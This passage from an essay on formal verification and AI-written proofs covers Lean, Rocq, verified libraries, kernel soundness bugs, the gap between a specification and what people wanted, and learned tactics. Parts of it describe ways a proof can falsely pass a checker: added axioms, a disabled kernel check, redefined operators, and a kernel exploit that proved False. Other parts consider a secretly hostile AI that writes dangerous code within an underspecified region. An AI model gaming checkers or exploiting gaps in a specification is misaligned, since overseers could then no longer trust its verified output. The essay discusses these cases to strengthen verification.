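2. Each pass preserves it. If total is i(i + 1)/2, adding i + 1 gives (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, which is the same formula for the next value of i. A pass happens only when i is less than n, so the next value is at most n.
3. Once the loop has stopped, it implies the claim. The loop stops when i is no longer less than n. Since i is also at most n, it equals n, and total is n(n + 1)/2.

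The condition that i is at most n looks too obvious to mention, but the third step fails without it, because i could be larger than n. Much of the work of verification is finding missing conditions like this and proving the lemmas that connect them. CompCert's proofs have eight times as many lines as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025). In the Dafny language, an SMT solver does much of the proving, but users often still have to write the loop invariants and other hints. Most programmers have never learned the logic this requires.

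### Learning to write proofs and find invariants

Sanchez-Stern and colleagues built Proverbot9001 to automate some of this work. They trained it on the proofs in 162 of CompCert's files and tested it on 501 theorems from 13 others. One small network scores the possible tactics, using the first symbol of the goal, the previous tactic and the assumption whose text most resembles the goal. Other networks score the possible arguments for each tactic, such as an assumption or an earlier lemma. Proverbot9001 multiplies the two scores, tries the best combinations in Rocq and continues the search from the most likely one. It abandons a branch when the new goal is at least as hard as one it has already reached.

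Proverbot9001 proved 97 of the theorems, or 19%, nearly four times the rate of the best earlier learning system. Automatic solvers proved 7% by themselves and 28% in combination with Proverbot9001, which left almost three-quarters of the proofs for people to write. The only arguments Proverbot9001 could give a tactic were a symbol from the goal, an assumption or an existing lemma, so it could not propose a new formula, which finding a loop invariant usually requires.

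*Learning to Find Proofs and Theorems by Learning to Refine Search Strategies* (Laurent and Platzer, 2022) worked on invariants directly, starting from the routine that experts use. Suppose a loop runs while y is less than 1000, and each pass adds y to x and then adds 1 to y. The claim is that x is at least y when the loop stops. An expert first tries the claim itself, x ≥ y, as the invariant. For it to hold after a pass, x + y ≥ y + 1 must be true, which simplifies to x ≥ 1. That doesn't follow from x ≥ y, so the expert adds x ≥ 1 to the invariant. x ≥ 1 still holds after a pass if y ≥ 0, and y ≥ 0 always continues to hold because y only grows. If x starts at 1 and y at 0, all three facts are true at the start, and together they form an invariant.

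Laurent and Platzer wrote this routine as a program that leaves some choices open. When a step of the proof fails, a procedure lists extra assumptions that would repair it, and a neural network helps a tree search choose among them. The network trains by trial and error with AlphaZero, the algorithm on which DeepMind modeled AlphaProof. The reward is 1 for success and −1 for failure, less 0.2 for each part of the invariant, so the three-part invariant above would earn 0.4.

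This training needs no human proofs, but it does need practice problems. If loops and claims about them were generated at random, most of the claims would be invalid and most of the valid ones trivial. A second network, the teacher, therefore learns to generate the problems. It receives random requirements, such as that the loop must contain a conditional, then picks an invariant, builds a loop that preserves it and hides the invariant from the solver. An expert still has to write the strategies for the solver and the teacher, and Laurent and Platzer tested the approach only on loop invariants.

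### Turning fuzz tests into theorems

A language model can write invariants, lemmas and tactics without needing a strategy designed for each kind of problem. *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic and the formal methods company Theorem, describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The researchers include Jason Gross and Rajashree Agrawal, who earlier worked on the compact proofs about one-layer transformers.

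The proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, as the Russian news site OpenNET reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026). A compiled program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines, or 33 per instruction. CompCert has only 100,000 lines, but the totals aren't directly comparable because CompCert's developers proved that a compiler translates programs correctly, a much richer property than those proved in the new study.

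Writing a separate specification for each library would have been a huge job, so the researchers started from existing tests. The libraries all belong to OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that looks for bugs by fuzzing. A fuzzer runs a program on enormous numbers of random or slightly altered inputs and checks for crashes. To fuzz a library, programmers write short test programs that accept any string of bytes and pass it to one of the library's functions.

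A fuzzer can show only that the test program survives the inputs it tries. The researchers automatically converted each test into a theorem about every input of up to 64 MB. The number of such inputs has over 150 million digits. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the theorem is that the program exits normally, without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. In a memory-safety error, the program uses memory it shouldn't, which attackers can often exploit. An assertion is a check that stops the program if some condition is false, so the theorem also covers any condition on the result that the test's author asserted.

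Claude proved these theorems about machine code for RISC-V, a type of processor. Working at this level makes the proofs long, but nobody has to trust the compiler. Keles (2026) adds in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* that one model of the processor works for programs in many languages, whereas proofs about source code need a separate semantics for each language.

If a library has a bug that can crash the test program, the theorem is false and cannot be proved, just as the proof for the speed controller fails when someone types 19 instead of 20. Claude found hundreds of bugs that fuzzing had missed, some for years, and prepared fixes. In libexpat, a library that reads XML files, certain inputs caused a buffer overflow, in which a program runs past the end of an area of memory.

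Writing a formal model of software can expose bugs before any proof is finished. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) describes how Boris Cherny, who leads Anthropic's Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 rewrite an agent-building toolkit as a formal model, mostly in Lean. A couple of short prompts led to 16 proposed code changes that fixed bugs. Tolmach and Klaus, who work at a verification company, call this an excellent way to find bugs but point out that it doesn't show the code is correct.

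### From "never crashes" to "does the right thing"

The theorems in Anthropic's study apply to 239 test programs, so they don't cover library functions that no test program uses. They also rely on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux. Anthropic and Theorem acknowledge that most people run these libraries on x86 or ARM processors, and with a different version of the standard C library. Libraries compiled for those processors consist of different instructions, so the theorems don't apply to them. Ordinary users today probably benefit most from the bug fixes, because correcting the source code helps on every processor.

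Researchers at the security company Zellic and its partner V12 are trying to close this gap. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes a proof that covers a Linux program's run on x86 from launch to exit. Ordinary desktop software is much harder to reason about. For example, comparing two strings takes 14 instructions with 4 jumps in the RISC-V version, but 316 with 45 jumps in the version Zellic's x86 program uses. The proof assumes one specific processor, and the theorem still allows the program to crash during startup.

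A program can do the wrong thing without crashing, as when a file-sharing service shows private files to strangers. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs and notes that they rarely trigger the failures that automated tools detect. To prove that a program has none, someone must first write down what the program is supposed to do.

For some software, people have already defined what the code should do. The public document RFC 1950 defines zlib, a common format for compressed data, and Claude proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to it. Cryptographers have also defined exactly what a secure messaging protocol should guarantee. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to prove such guarantees for the code behind the messaging app Signal, compiled for 64-bit ARM processors.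 One of these guarantees is forward secrecy, which means that someone who steals a user's current keys still can't read earlier messages.

Chaudhuri and colleagues divided the work among several agents. One wrote the specifications in Lean with human guidance, and others searched for proofs by themselves. The system accepted a proof only if Lean's kernel checked it against the approved specification, which stopped the agents from proving something easier. They produced about 6.5 million lines. According to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026), the proofs cover a small program built from Signal's library for one-to-one conversations, not the whole library.

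### lean-zip: a program written and proved by agents

Signal's programmers had written their code without any proof in mind. An AI can also write a program and its proof together. Ten AI agents, working autonomously, wrote an implementation of zlib in Lean called lean-zip and proved that compressing data and then decompressing it returns the original. In simplified notation, for any data under 1 gigabyte and any compression level:

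decompress(compress(data, level)) = data

Such a theorem can make optimization safer. Programmers are often reluctant to replace a slow, clear routine with a fast, obscure one because the new routine may have a bug their tests miss. An agent could try faster compressors and keep only those for which it could prove the same round-trip theorem. The theorem wouldn't prevent the compression ratio from getting worse, though, since a program that left all data unchanged would also satisfy it.

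*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an outsider's test of the guarantee. The tester removed the theorems and documentation from lean-zip so that Claude would not realize the code was verified and give up early, then told Claude to attack it. Claude ran 16 fuzzers for about 19 hours and wrote 48 malicious files by hand. In 105,823,818 runs, it found no memory errors in lean-zip's own code. Still unaware of the proofs, it rated the program among the most memory-safe it had analyzed.

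Claude did find two bugs in code that the proofs did not cover. The first was in the Lean runtime, C++ code that manages memory for compiled Lean programs. To store n bytes, the runtime reserves 24 + n. If n is 2⁶⁴ − 1, the largest 64-bit number, the sum wraps around to 23, as in Hoare's example of 2 + 3. The runtime then reserves only 23 bytes and may write far more data than that. A 156-byte ZIP file with a falsely stated content size of 2⁶⁴ − 1 bytes could trigger this. The bug affected every version of Lean at the time, and its discovery led to a proposed fix.

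The second bug was in the code that opens ZIP archives, a part of lean-zip the agents had proved nothing about. This code used the size stated in the file without checking it, so a tiny file with a stated size of several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) made the program run out of memory and stop. The standard unzip program compares the stated size with the real one first.

In 2011, researchers who tested many compilers likewise found no bugs in CompCert's verified optimization stages but did find some in its unverified front end. Both cases suggest that proofs work very well for the code they cover, and that testers should concentrate on the rest.

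### Trusting the program without understanding the model

Users of lean-zip don't need to know how the ten agents chose their algorithms or whether their written reasoning was honest. If the theorem states the right property, and Lean's kernel and runtime work correctly, decompressing the compressed data returns the original. This is the idea of proof-carrying code, with an opaque AI as the untrusted supplier. In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) writes that he would rather have an AI prove its code correct than have people review it.

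People can therefore deal with a model's opacity by verifying its output instead of explaining the model. Someone has to read the specification and the assumptions about the machine, but not the proof. For Signal, the specification and assumptions total about 26,000 lines, or one line for every 250 lines of proof. That is still a lot to read, but a team of experts could do it, whereas nobody can read the billions of weights in the model that wrote the proof.

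The company could build the speed controller the same way, by asking Claude for a program, a specification and a proof instead of training a network to drive. The safety inspector would read the specification and run the checker. Even if Claude were secretly trying to make the car crash, it could not write a program that passed this check and exceeded a speed of 5 near an obstacle. It could still write one that behaves dangerously at a distance of 21, where the specification doesn't limit the output, so people need a more complete specification when they trust the model less.

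The approach suits tasks that a model can do by writing code and whose requirements people can state exactly, such as compiling programs, reading files, encrypting messages and controlling simple machines. It works less well for software closer to the user. Keles compares a database to a car's engine and a user interface to its seat. Engineers can specify exactly what the engine must do, but they have no formula for what makes a seat comfortable.

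Formal verification doesn't apply to a model's judgments and conversation. If a patient asks a chatbot whether to have an operation, the answer isn't a program, and nobody has a formal specification of good medical advice. When an AI agent answers a company's email, engineers could verify a filter that lets it write only to approved addresses, but the filter wouldn't guarantee that the messages are truthful or wise. People who want to know whether to trust a model in these roles still have to test it or study how it works.

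## What does a machine-checked proof leave unproved, and does it explain anything?

When Lean's kernel accepts a proof, people learn that one formal statement follows from Lean's axioms. They still have to check whether the statement means what they think it means, and they may not know why it is true.

In a Xena post of November 2026, Kevin Buzzard listed four questions to settle before anyone calls an AI-written result correct because Lean checked it:

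1. Does the Lean statement match the theorem in the paper?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code really prove that statement?
4. Does the code exploit a bug in the kernel?

Computers can do most of the work on the last three. The first needs a reader.

### Does the statement match the theorem?

Fermat's Last Theorem fits on one line, and it is still easy to get wrong. Here is a version of Buzzard's example:

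```
def Fermat : Prop :=
  ∀ x y z n : ℕ, 3 ≤ n → x^n + y^n ≠ z^n
```

This looks like the claim that xⁿ + yⁿ never equals zⁿ when n is 3 or more. But ℕ, Lean's set of natural numbers, includes 0. If x, y and z are all 0 and n is 3, both sides equal 0, so the statement is false. Lean compiles the line anyway, because a person can define a statement without claiming to prove it. Claude proved a version with three more assumptions, that each of the three numbers is greater than 0, as Asher (2026) notes in *What did the Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem formalize?*

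The mistake with 0 would do little harm, since a sound kernel won't accept a proof of a false statement. A mistake that makes a statement easier to prove is more dangerous. Sonny's *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not* presents six tiny misleading files that Lean builds successfully.

| What the file does | What it seems to prove | What exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| Adds 2 + 2 = 5 as an axiom | 2 + 2 = 5 | The list of axioms used |
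| Leaves a placeholder instead of a proof | 2 + 2 = 5 | A warning and the list of axioms |
| Turns off the kernel's check | 2 + 2 = 5 | Running the kernel again |
| Uses a number system with only one number | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the statement |
| Redefines the plus sign to add an extra 1 | 2 + 2 = 5 | Reading the definitions |
| Leaves "at least 2" out of the definition of a prime | 1 is prime | Reading the definitions |

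The equation is true in the system with one number, because 2, 4 and 5 are all names for 0 there. Checking the last three files with a second kernel doesn't help, because their proofs are valid.

Reading the definitions can be a big job. The statement of Axiom's theorem about finite simple groups depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in Tau Ceti, an AI-written library. Most of the 26 exceptional groups have no definition in Mathlib. Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked Tau Ceti's definitions carefully, and he thinks the best evidence by far that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it.

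The proof is still some evidence that the definitions are right, because the theorem claims that a list of groups is complete. If one definition described the wrong group, the right group would probably be missing from the list, and the theorem would be false and impossible to prove. But a definition that let in groups that don't belong would only make the theorem easier to prove. For an open problem, there is no proof to serve as evidence. One formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, an unsolved problem in geometry, needs over 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib.

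### Checking hundreds of papers at once

OpenAI's release of 722 papers in October 2026 contains many examples of this problem. Buzzard found that for around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra from 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is one of the paper's corollaries. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and Buzzard's impression is that it published before some of the formalizations were finished.

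Four days after the release, Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) wrote in *On mass-produced math* that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. A month later, many of the papers still hadn't gone through Buzzard's tests, although he had no reason to expect them to fail.

Papers without formal proofs carry the more familiar risk of mathematical error. OpenAI withdrew three such papers because of a sign error in one of them, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). The other two relied on a construction from that paper. Leech and colleagues counted 14 more papers that needed repairs, which they consider normal for mathematics at this level.

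AI can help with the reading too. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes how an AI-written website applied Buzzard's questions to the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file. But when AI agents compared the pages with the files, they found many sentences that didn't match, and the site corrected 13 that overstated what the files prove. Anyone who relies on such a comparison has to trust the agents, since no kernel checks their work.

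### Compiling the code and listing its axioms

Buzzard could compile Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem only on the 96-core machine that Anthropic lent him. Few mathematicians have access to such a machine, so for the largest proofs most people must rely on someone else's report that the code compiles. AI-written code could also, in theory, delete files on the computer that runs it, so Buzzard used a sandbox, an isolated part of the computer.

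Code that compiles today may not compile next year. When Artificial Wasteland's agents tried compiling the 26 files with the newest version of Lean, 2 failed because the language had changed.

A file can also compile without proving its theorem, as in the examples of the added axiom and the placeholder. Lean's developers offer a tool called Comparator to check for this. According to its page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, the user supplies a "challenge" file with the trusted statement, a "solution" file from the prover, and a list of permitted axioms. The list usually has three axioms, including the axiom of choice, which most mathematicians accept.

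The check marks that Lean's editor displays beside a finished theorem give less protection. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows them next to a few lines of nonsense. The security company's researchers exploited a bug in how Lean splits strings of text. The bug was not in the kernel, but a user who looked only at the marks would have thought the theorem was proved.

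### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with help from AI. Lean's kernel accepted it, and so did nanoda, the main independent checker.

Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced Kumar's file to a short proof of "False", a statement that should have no proof. Any statement follows from "False", so the same trick could have "proved" the Riemann hypothesis or its negation. Lean's developers had a fix an hour after Gopinathan's report.

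*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (De Moura, 2026) explains the bug, which involves inductive types. A user defines an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members. A tree, for example, might consist of a label and a list of smaller trees. This definition is nested because the new type, "tree", appears inside another type, "list of trees".

To process a nested definition, the kernel replaces the inner type with an auxiliary one. Some types have parameters that none of their parts use, and the kernel lost these parameters during the replacement, so it never checked their contents. An attacker could put an expression there that violated the type rules, then use the definition to prove False.

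An honest user was very unlikely to do this by accident, since the part of Lean that reads ordinary source code rejects the bad expression. Kumar's file bypassed that part with a program that sends the definition directly to the kernel. According to Lean's release note (2026), the attack worked even against Comparator. De Moura rejected the suggestion that Lean should forbid such programs, because an attacker could also edit Lean's compiled files directly, so the kernel has to catch bad definitions by itself.

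### How much do extra checkers help?

Nanoda did check the neglected parameters. But the version that accepted the disproof was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which nanoda's developer had since fixed. The file passed both checkers because Lean's kernel skipped its bad expression and the old nanoda wrongly accepted it. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, but he can't rule out that the AI had seen the report of nanoda's bug.

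De Moura concludes that independent checkers work, since the attack needed two different bugs, but that users need up-to-date versions. Paulson (2026), who created the proof assistant Isabelle, is unimpressed. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, he says he knows of no case in which a separate checker has caught an error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. He compares using one to towing a spare car in case of a breakdown, only to find that the spare doesn't start either.

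Paulson would rather have a smaller kernel. In set theory or simple type theory, a few basic principles are enough to derive recursive data types as theorems. The derivation takes a lot of work, but because it happens outside the kernel, a mistake in it can't create a contradiction. Lean's kernel has inductive types built in, and the bug was there. Paulson acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too.

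The evidence since then favors having both. A researcher at OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel and found several. Nanoda caught all of them. But another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developer had ported that part from the official code. Extra checkers help most when people write them independently, though an attacker can still look for a weakness in each one.

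By October, Lean came with four additional kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Claude wrote one of them, con-leche, and proved it consistent under close human supervision. The theorem is that everything con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so it cannot accept a proof of False. Con-leche can check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

Relying on this theorem still means trusting Lean's official kernel, which checked it, and Lean's compiler, which turned con-leche into a running program. The developers therefore had an AI translate con-leche into Rust, another programming language, and proved that the translation follows the same algorithm. A bug in Lean's compiler is unlikely to exist in Rust's as well.

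The theorem also assumes that set theory is consistent. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent logic this powerful can't prove its own consistency. But mathematicians know exactly how much they are assuming. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) compares Lean's logic with standard set theory plus infinitely many "inaccessible cardinals", which are infinite sizes so large that standard set theory can't prove they exist. It shows that the two systems prove the same statements about whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. Fermat's Last Theorem and the Riemann hypothesis can both be written as statements of this kind.

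### The specification gap in software

The specification gap is the difference between what a specification requires and what people wanted. A mathematical theorem is about objects such as numbers or groups, which an engineer can't test against anything outside their definitions. A theorem about software is meant to apply to a program on a real machine, but strictly it applies only to a formal model of the program. Both the model and the specification can be wrong.

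In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write such a model of CPython, the program that runs almost all Python code. Agents copied its functions into Lean line by line. Python has no precise written definition to compare the copies with, so the agents ran each copy and CPython on tens of thousands of inputs. By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed this test and a review by a second agent. The theorems about the copies are exact, but the evidence that the copies match CPython comes from testing, which proof was supposed to improve on.

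One of these functions counts the numbers in a range. For the range from 0 up to but not including 10 in steps of 3, which contains 0, 3, 6 and 9, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0)/3 = 4. In the Lean copy, the arithmetic wraps around at 2⁶⁴. This matches CPython on Linux, where the C type used here has 64 bits. On Windows the same type has 32 bits, so the arithmetic wraps around at 2³². A proof for one convention doesn't automatically apply to the other, as with Hoare's machine whose largest integer is 3.

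Even if the model is perfect, the specification may be too weak. For example, a program could satisfy the speed controller's specification by always returning 0.

Trying to prove things about the copies still led to 418 bug reports, and about 55 of the bugs let ordinary Python code crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

### Knowing that a theorem is true and knowing why

The loop invariant for adding up the numbers from 1 to n proves that the total is n(n + 1)/2. Someone who follows this proof will be certain of the formula but may still wonder where it comes from. Another proof writes the sum twice, the second time backwards:

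```
1 +    2    + ... + (n − 1) + n
n + (n − 1) + ... +    2    + 1
```

Each of the n columns adds up to n + 1, so twice the total is n(n + 1). The reader can now see why both factors appear and why their product is divided by 2.

The philosopher Mark Steiner proposed in *Mathematical Explanation* (1978) that an explanatory proof depends on a characteristic property of something in the theorem, and that varying the property gives related theorems. Here the property is even spacing. If 3, 7, 11, 15 and 19 are written above the same numbers in reverse, each of the five columns adds up to 22, so the list adds up to 5 × 22/2 = 55. The argument fails for 1, 4 and 9 because they aren't evenly spaced, and the columns add up to 10, 8 and 10.

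Marc Lange (2009) argued that proofs by induction generally don't explain the theorems they prove. An induction can begin at 1 and work upward, or begin at 5 and work in both directions. If the first proof explained the case of 5 by the case of 1, the second would explain the case of 1 by the case of 5. Each case would then explain the other, which Lange thought impossible. Michael Resnik and David Kushner (1987) doubted that proofs divide into those that explain and those that don't. They argued that whether a proof explains depends on what the person asking wants to know.

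In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem, which says that four colors are enough to color any flat map so that neighboring regions differ. They reduced the problem to well over a thousand configurations and had a computer check them. In *The Four-Color Problem and Its Philosophical Significance* (1979), Thomas Tymoczko objected that no mathematician could survey this proof, meaning read it through and take it in. People believed the theorem partly because of a computer's output, as they might believe the result of an experiment. He argued that if this counted as a proof, the concept of proof had changed.

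Paul Teller replied in 1980 that people survey a proof to check whether it is valid, but that a proof doesn't have to be surveyable to be a proof. Proof assistants strengthen Teller's case, because a kernel checks proofs more reliably than a human referee. In 2005, Georges Gonthier completed a formal proof of the four-color theorem in Coq, which removed most of the remaining doubt about the theorem. But the proof still goes through hundreds of cases, so it doesn't give a simple reason why four colors are enough.

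### What do people need to understand?

Tymoczko's worry applies more strongly to the proofs of 2026. Appel and Haken understood their own strategy and left only the checking of cases to a machine, whereas Claude wrote arguments for the Riemann hypothesis that were outside Alpöge's expertise.

In *Asking the Right Question*, Miranda (2026) thinks nobody needs to hold every line of a generated proof in their head if they understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions. For Fermat's Last Theorem, that means understanding a few lines instead of 13 million. Miranda adds that people have to read these few lines carefully, because a valid proof of the wrong statement is worse than no proof.

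Langley, a security engineer, makes a similar point about software in *We have proof automation now* (2026). In theory, once the statement is right, it matters only that a proof exists. In practice, someone has to repair the proof whenever the code changes, and a complicated proof can use up the checker's memory. Caring only that a proof exists suits programs, since people who compress a file want their data back and few care why the algorithm works.

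Mathematicians usually also want a proof to give them methods for the next problem. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is of limited use for this. Asher used AI agents to compare parts of it with the published papers and found that some intermediate results cover only Frey curves, which mathematicians construct from a supposed solution to Fermat's equation. That is enough to prove the theorem, but a reader interested in other curves needs the more general result in the paper, which Lean may not have checked.

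STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lets authors use AI but requires a video with every paper submitted for 2027. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* says the video is required because people can now use AI to solve important open problems without understanding the problem or why anyone studies it. Such authors couldn't answer basic questions after a talk, and the conference exists partly so that researchers can learn from one another.

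According to STOC's *Author Video Instructions*, the video should last 20 to 30 minutes and show at least one author explaining the main ideas. Authors may use AI to help with the slides but not to give the talk. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. The committee also limited each author to five papers, but submissions still grew to 1,665, about twice the number in each of the previous two years.

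Miranda is mostly concerned with whether a result is true, which a kernel can settle, while the STOC committee mostly wants someone in the room who can teach it. A recorded talk is a fairly weak test of this ability, since an author could memorize a script that an AI wrote. Live questions would be harder to prepare for. The committee describes the rules as experiments.

### Can people make machine proofs shorter and clearer?

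Perhaps every long proof could be replaced by a better one. In a talk titled *Explaining computational phenomena* (2026), Christiano presented a formal version of the conjecture that every surprising fact about computation has a good explanation. He argued from the history of mathematics that such explanations might also be found efficiently. The four-color theorem is a partial example. In 1997, Neil Robertson and colleagues published a new proof with only 633 configurations, though they still needed a computer to check them.

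Machine-written proofs are often much longer than they need to be. In March 2026, the company Math Inc. had an AI formalize the proof of the best way to pack spheres in 24 dimensions. Hales reports that the result was about 500,000 lines long and was later pruned to about 200,000. Anthropic's researchers shortened the proof of the Riemann hypothesis by a factor of more than 200.

*ProofOptimizer* (Gu et al., 2025) trained a language model specifically to shorten Lean proofs. It used expert iteration, in which a model trains on its own successes, here rewrites that were shorter and that Lean accepted. The model cut the length of machine-written proofs by 87% on miniF2F's high-school problems and by 57% on problems from the Putnam competition. The shorter proofs also took Lean less time to check.

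But a shorter proof may explain less. The proof by induction that 0 + n = n takes several lines, and a reader can see what each one does. The single tactic "omega" also proves it, but the reader sees only that Lean can do arithmetic. On a larger scale, the more readable of the two short editions of the Riemann proof is about four times as long as the compact one.

A program can count a proof's lines and reject any rewrite that the kernel won't accept. It has no comparable test for whether a lemma is stated at the right level of generality, or whether a mathematician would learn anything from it. Until someone finds one, a model can be trained to shorten proofs, but people will have to judge whether the results are clear.

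## Can a machine learn new proof techniques?

AI systems have proved theorems that nobody had proved before, but a new theorem doesn't always need a new technique. A student can solve an unfamiliar equation with the quadratic formula, for example. "New technique" can mean anything from a small shortcut to an idea that changes a field. The examples below come from the proof that 0 + n = n or from similar proofs.

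| What the prover does | Example |
|---|---|
| Reuses a known tactic | Tries induction on a new goal |
| Combines known tactics into a new one | Gives a single name to "do induction, simplify, then use the assumption" |
| Invents a lemma or a definition | Proves that a + b = b + a and uses this to skip the induction |
| Adds a rule of inference and proves it sound | Writes a program that recognizes even sums and proves that it never wrongly accepts one |
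| Finds an idea that opens a class of problems | Uses induction when nobody has used it before |

### Why a bad tactic does no harm

A program that learns tactics from poor examples can't get a false theorem accepted, because the kernel still checks the steps that each tactic expands into. Learned lemmas are safe too, because each one needs its own proof. A new definition can't make Lean prove a contradiction either, though a bad one can make a theorem mean something its readers don't expect.

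A rule of inference needs more care, because the kernel would apply it without checking any smaller steps. Suppose a prover often has to show that sums such as 4a + 6b + 10 are even, where a and b are whole numbers. It could write a program that returns "yes" when all the numbers written in the sum (here 4, 6 and 10) are even. It could then prove, once, that the sum is even whenever the program returns "yes". (Halve each of those numbers, and the original sum is twice the new one.) After that, the kernel only has to run the program, even for a sum with a thousand terms. Without this soundness proof, a bug could let false theorems through. For example, a program that skipped the last term would accept 4a + 3 as even.

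Logicians call this proof by reflection. Rocq's tactic "ring", which proves equations such as (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b², works this way, and Gonthier used reflection to check the many configurations in the four-color theorem. Claude did a larger task of this kind in 2026 when it wrote the proof checker con-leche and proved it consistent, although con-leche checks proofs in a logic that people had already designed. People know how to make a new rule safe, and a model can do that work too, but finding a rule or an idea worth adding is much harder.

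### Learning methods from worked examples

In the early 1980s Bernard Silver, at the University of Edinburgh, wrote a program that learned to solve equations from worked solutions that people gave it. The program, LP (Learning PRESS), extended an equation solver called PRESS. Each method in PRESS had a purpose. To solve log₂(x + 1) + log₂(x − 1) = 3, for example, PRESS would first combine the logarithms into log₂((x + 1)(x − 1)), which brings the x's closer together. Multiplying out leaves log₂(x² − 1) = 3, where x appears only once. PRESS could then undo one operation at a time to get x² = 9, and so x = 3.

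People wrote those methods by hand, whereas LP tried to work out the purpose of each step in a solution by itself. Suppose someone shows it this solution of cos x + 2 cos 2x + cos 3x = 0:

1. Replace cos x + cos 3x with 2 cos 2x cos x, which gives 2 cos 2x cos x + 2 cos 2x = 0.
2. Take out the common factor, which gives 2 cos 2x (cos x + 1) = 0.
3. Split this into two easier equations, cos 2x = 0 and cos x = −1.

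LP would go through the solution backwards. Splitting requires a product that equals zero, which the second step produces by taking out a factor. That step requires a common factor, which the first step produces. LP stored these reasons along with the steps. Given sin x + sin 2x + sin 3x = 0, a program that had memorized only the steps would be stuck, because the formula in the first step is for cosines. LP could look for any rule that produces a common factor, such as the one that turns sin x + sin 3x into 2 sin 2x cos x. The rest of the steps then work.

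Alan Bundy, who led the Edinburgh group, applied similar ideas to proofs. In proof planning, which he proposed in 1988, every tactic comes with a description of when it applies and what it achieves. A planner uses these descriptions to plan the whole proof, then runs the tactics to build it. The best-known method, rippling, is for proofs by induction. In the proof that 0 + n = n, the assumption is 0 + k = k and the goal is 0 + (k + 1) = k + 1. The two differ only by the "+ 1" on each side. Rippling allows only rewrites that move such differences outward, so it turns the left side into (0 + k) + 1. The assumption then applies to the part in parentheses. This restriction leaves a prover very few rewrites to try.

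Experts had to write the planning methods until Mateja Jamnik, Manfred Kerber and colleagues built a system in the early 2000s that learned them from examples. The system looked for the smallest general pattern that covered several proofs. In group theory, one proof might move the brackets twice, cancel an element against its inverse on the left, and drop the identity element. Another might move the brackets once and cancel on the right. The learned pattern would be to move brackets any number of times, cancel on either side, then drop the identity. This pattern also covers a proof that needs five bracket moves, more than either example used. A person still had to choose examples that shared a pattern.

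ML4PG, which Komendantskaya, Heras and Grov (2012) introduced in *Machine Learning in Proof General*, does this sorting automatically. When people prove theorems in Coq, it records six facts about each of the first five goals in a proof, including the tactic used, the main symbol in the goal and the number of new goals the tactic created. Standard clustering programs then use the resulting 30 features per proof to group similar proofs.

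One ML4PG example compares the theorem 0 = n × 0 with the theorem that appending an empty list to a list leaves it unchanged. The subjects have little in common, but both proofs start with induction and then simplify, and 18 of the 30 features match. The theorem 0 = 0 × n looks much closer to 0 = n × 0, yet its proof needs no induction. ML4PG would direct someone stuck on the list theorem to the proof of 0 = n × 0. They would have to adapt that proof themselves, because ML4PG finds similar proofs but doesn't write the new tactic that would cover them.

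### Giving recurring steps a name

Library learning writes new tactics by finding pieces that recur in solved problems and storing them as named, reusable parts. The usual rule for choosing which pieces to name is compression, meaning that a piece is worth naming if doing so reduces the total length of the library and the proofs.

Suppose three proofs of 10 steps each contain the same block of 6 steps. Storing the block once under a name takes 6 steps. Each proof then uses the name as a single step and keeps its other 4, so it has 5 steps. The total falls from 30 to 6 + 3 × 5 = 21. More generally, naming a block of m steps that appears k times saves k(m − 1) − m steps. If the block appears only once, the saving is −1, so naming it adds a step to the total.

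Shorter proofs are also easier to find. With 20 tactics to choose from at each step, there are 20¹⁰, or about 10 trillion, sequences of 10 steps. Adding the block as a 21st tactic shortens the same proof to 5 steps, and there are only about 4 million sequences of that length. The library has to be limited to useful tactics, though, because another 100 that don't help would raise that number to about 26 billion.

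DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues published in 2021, applied compression to programs. It works in rounds:

1. It searches for programs that solve a set of tasks, with a neural network suggesting which library functions to try.
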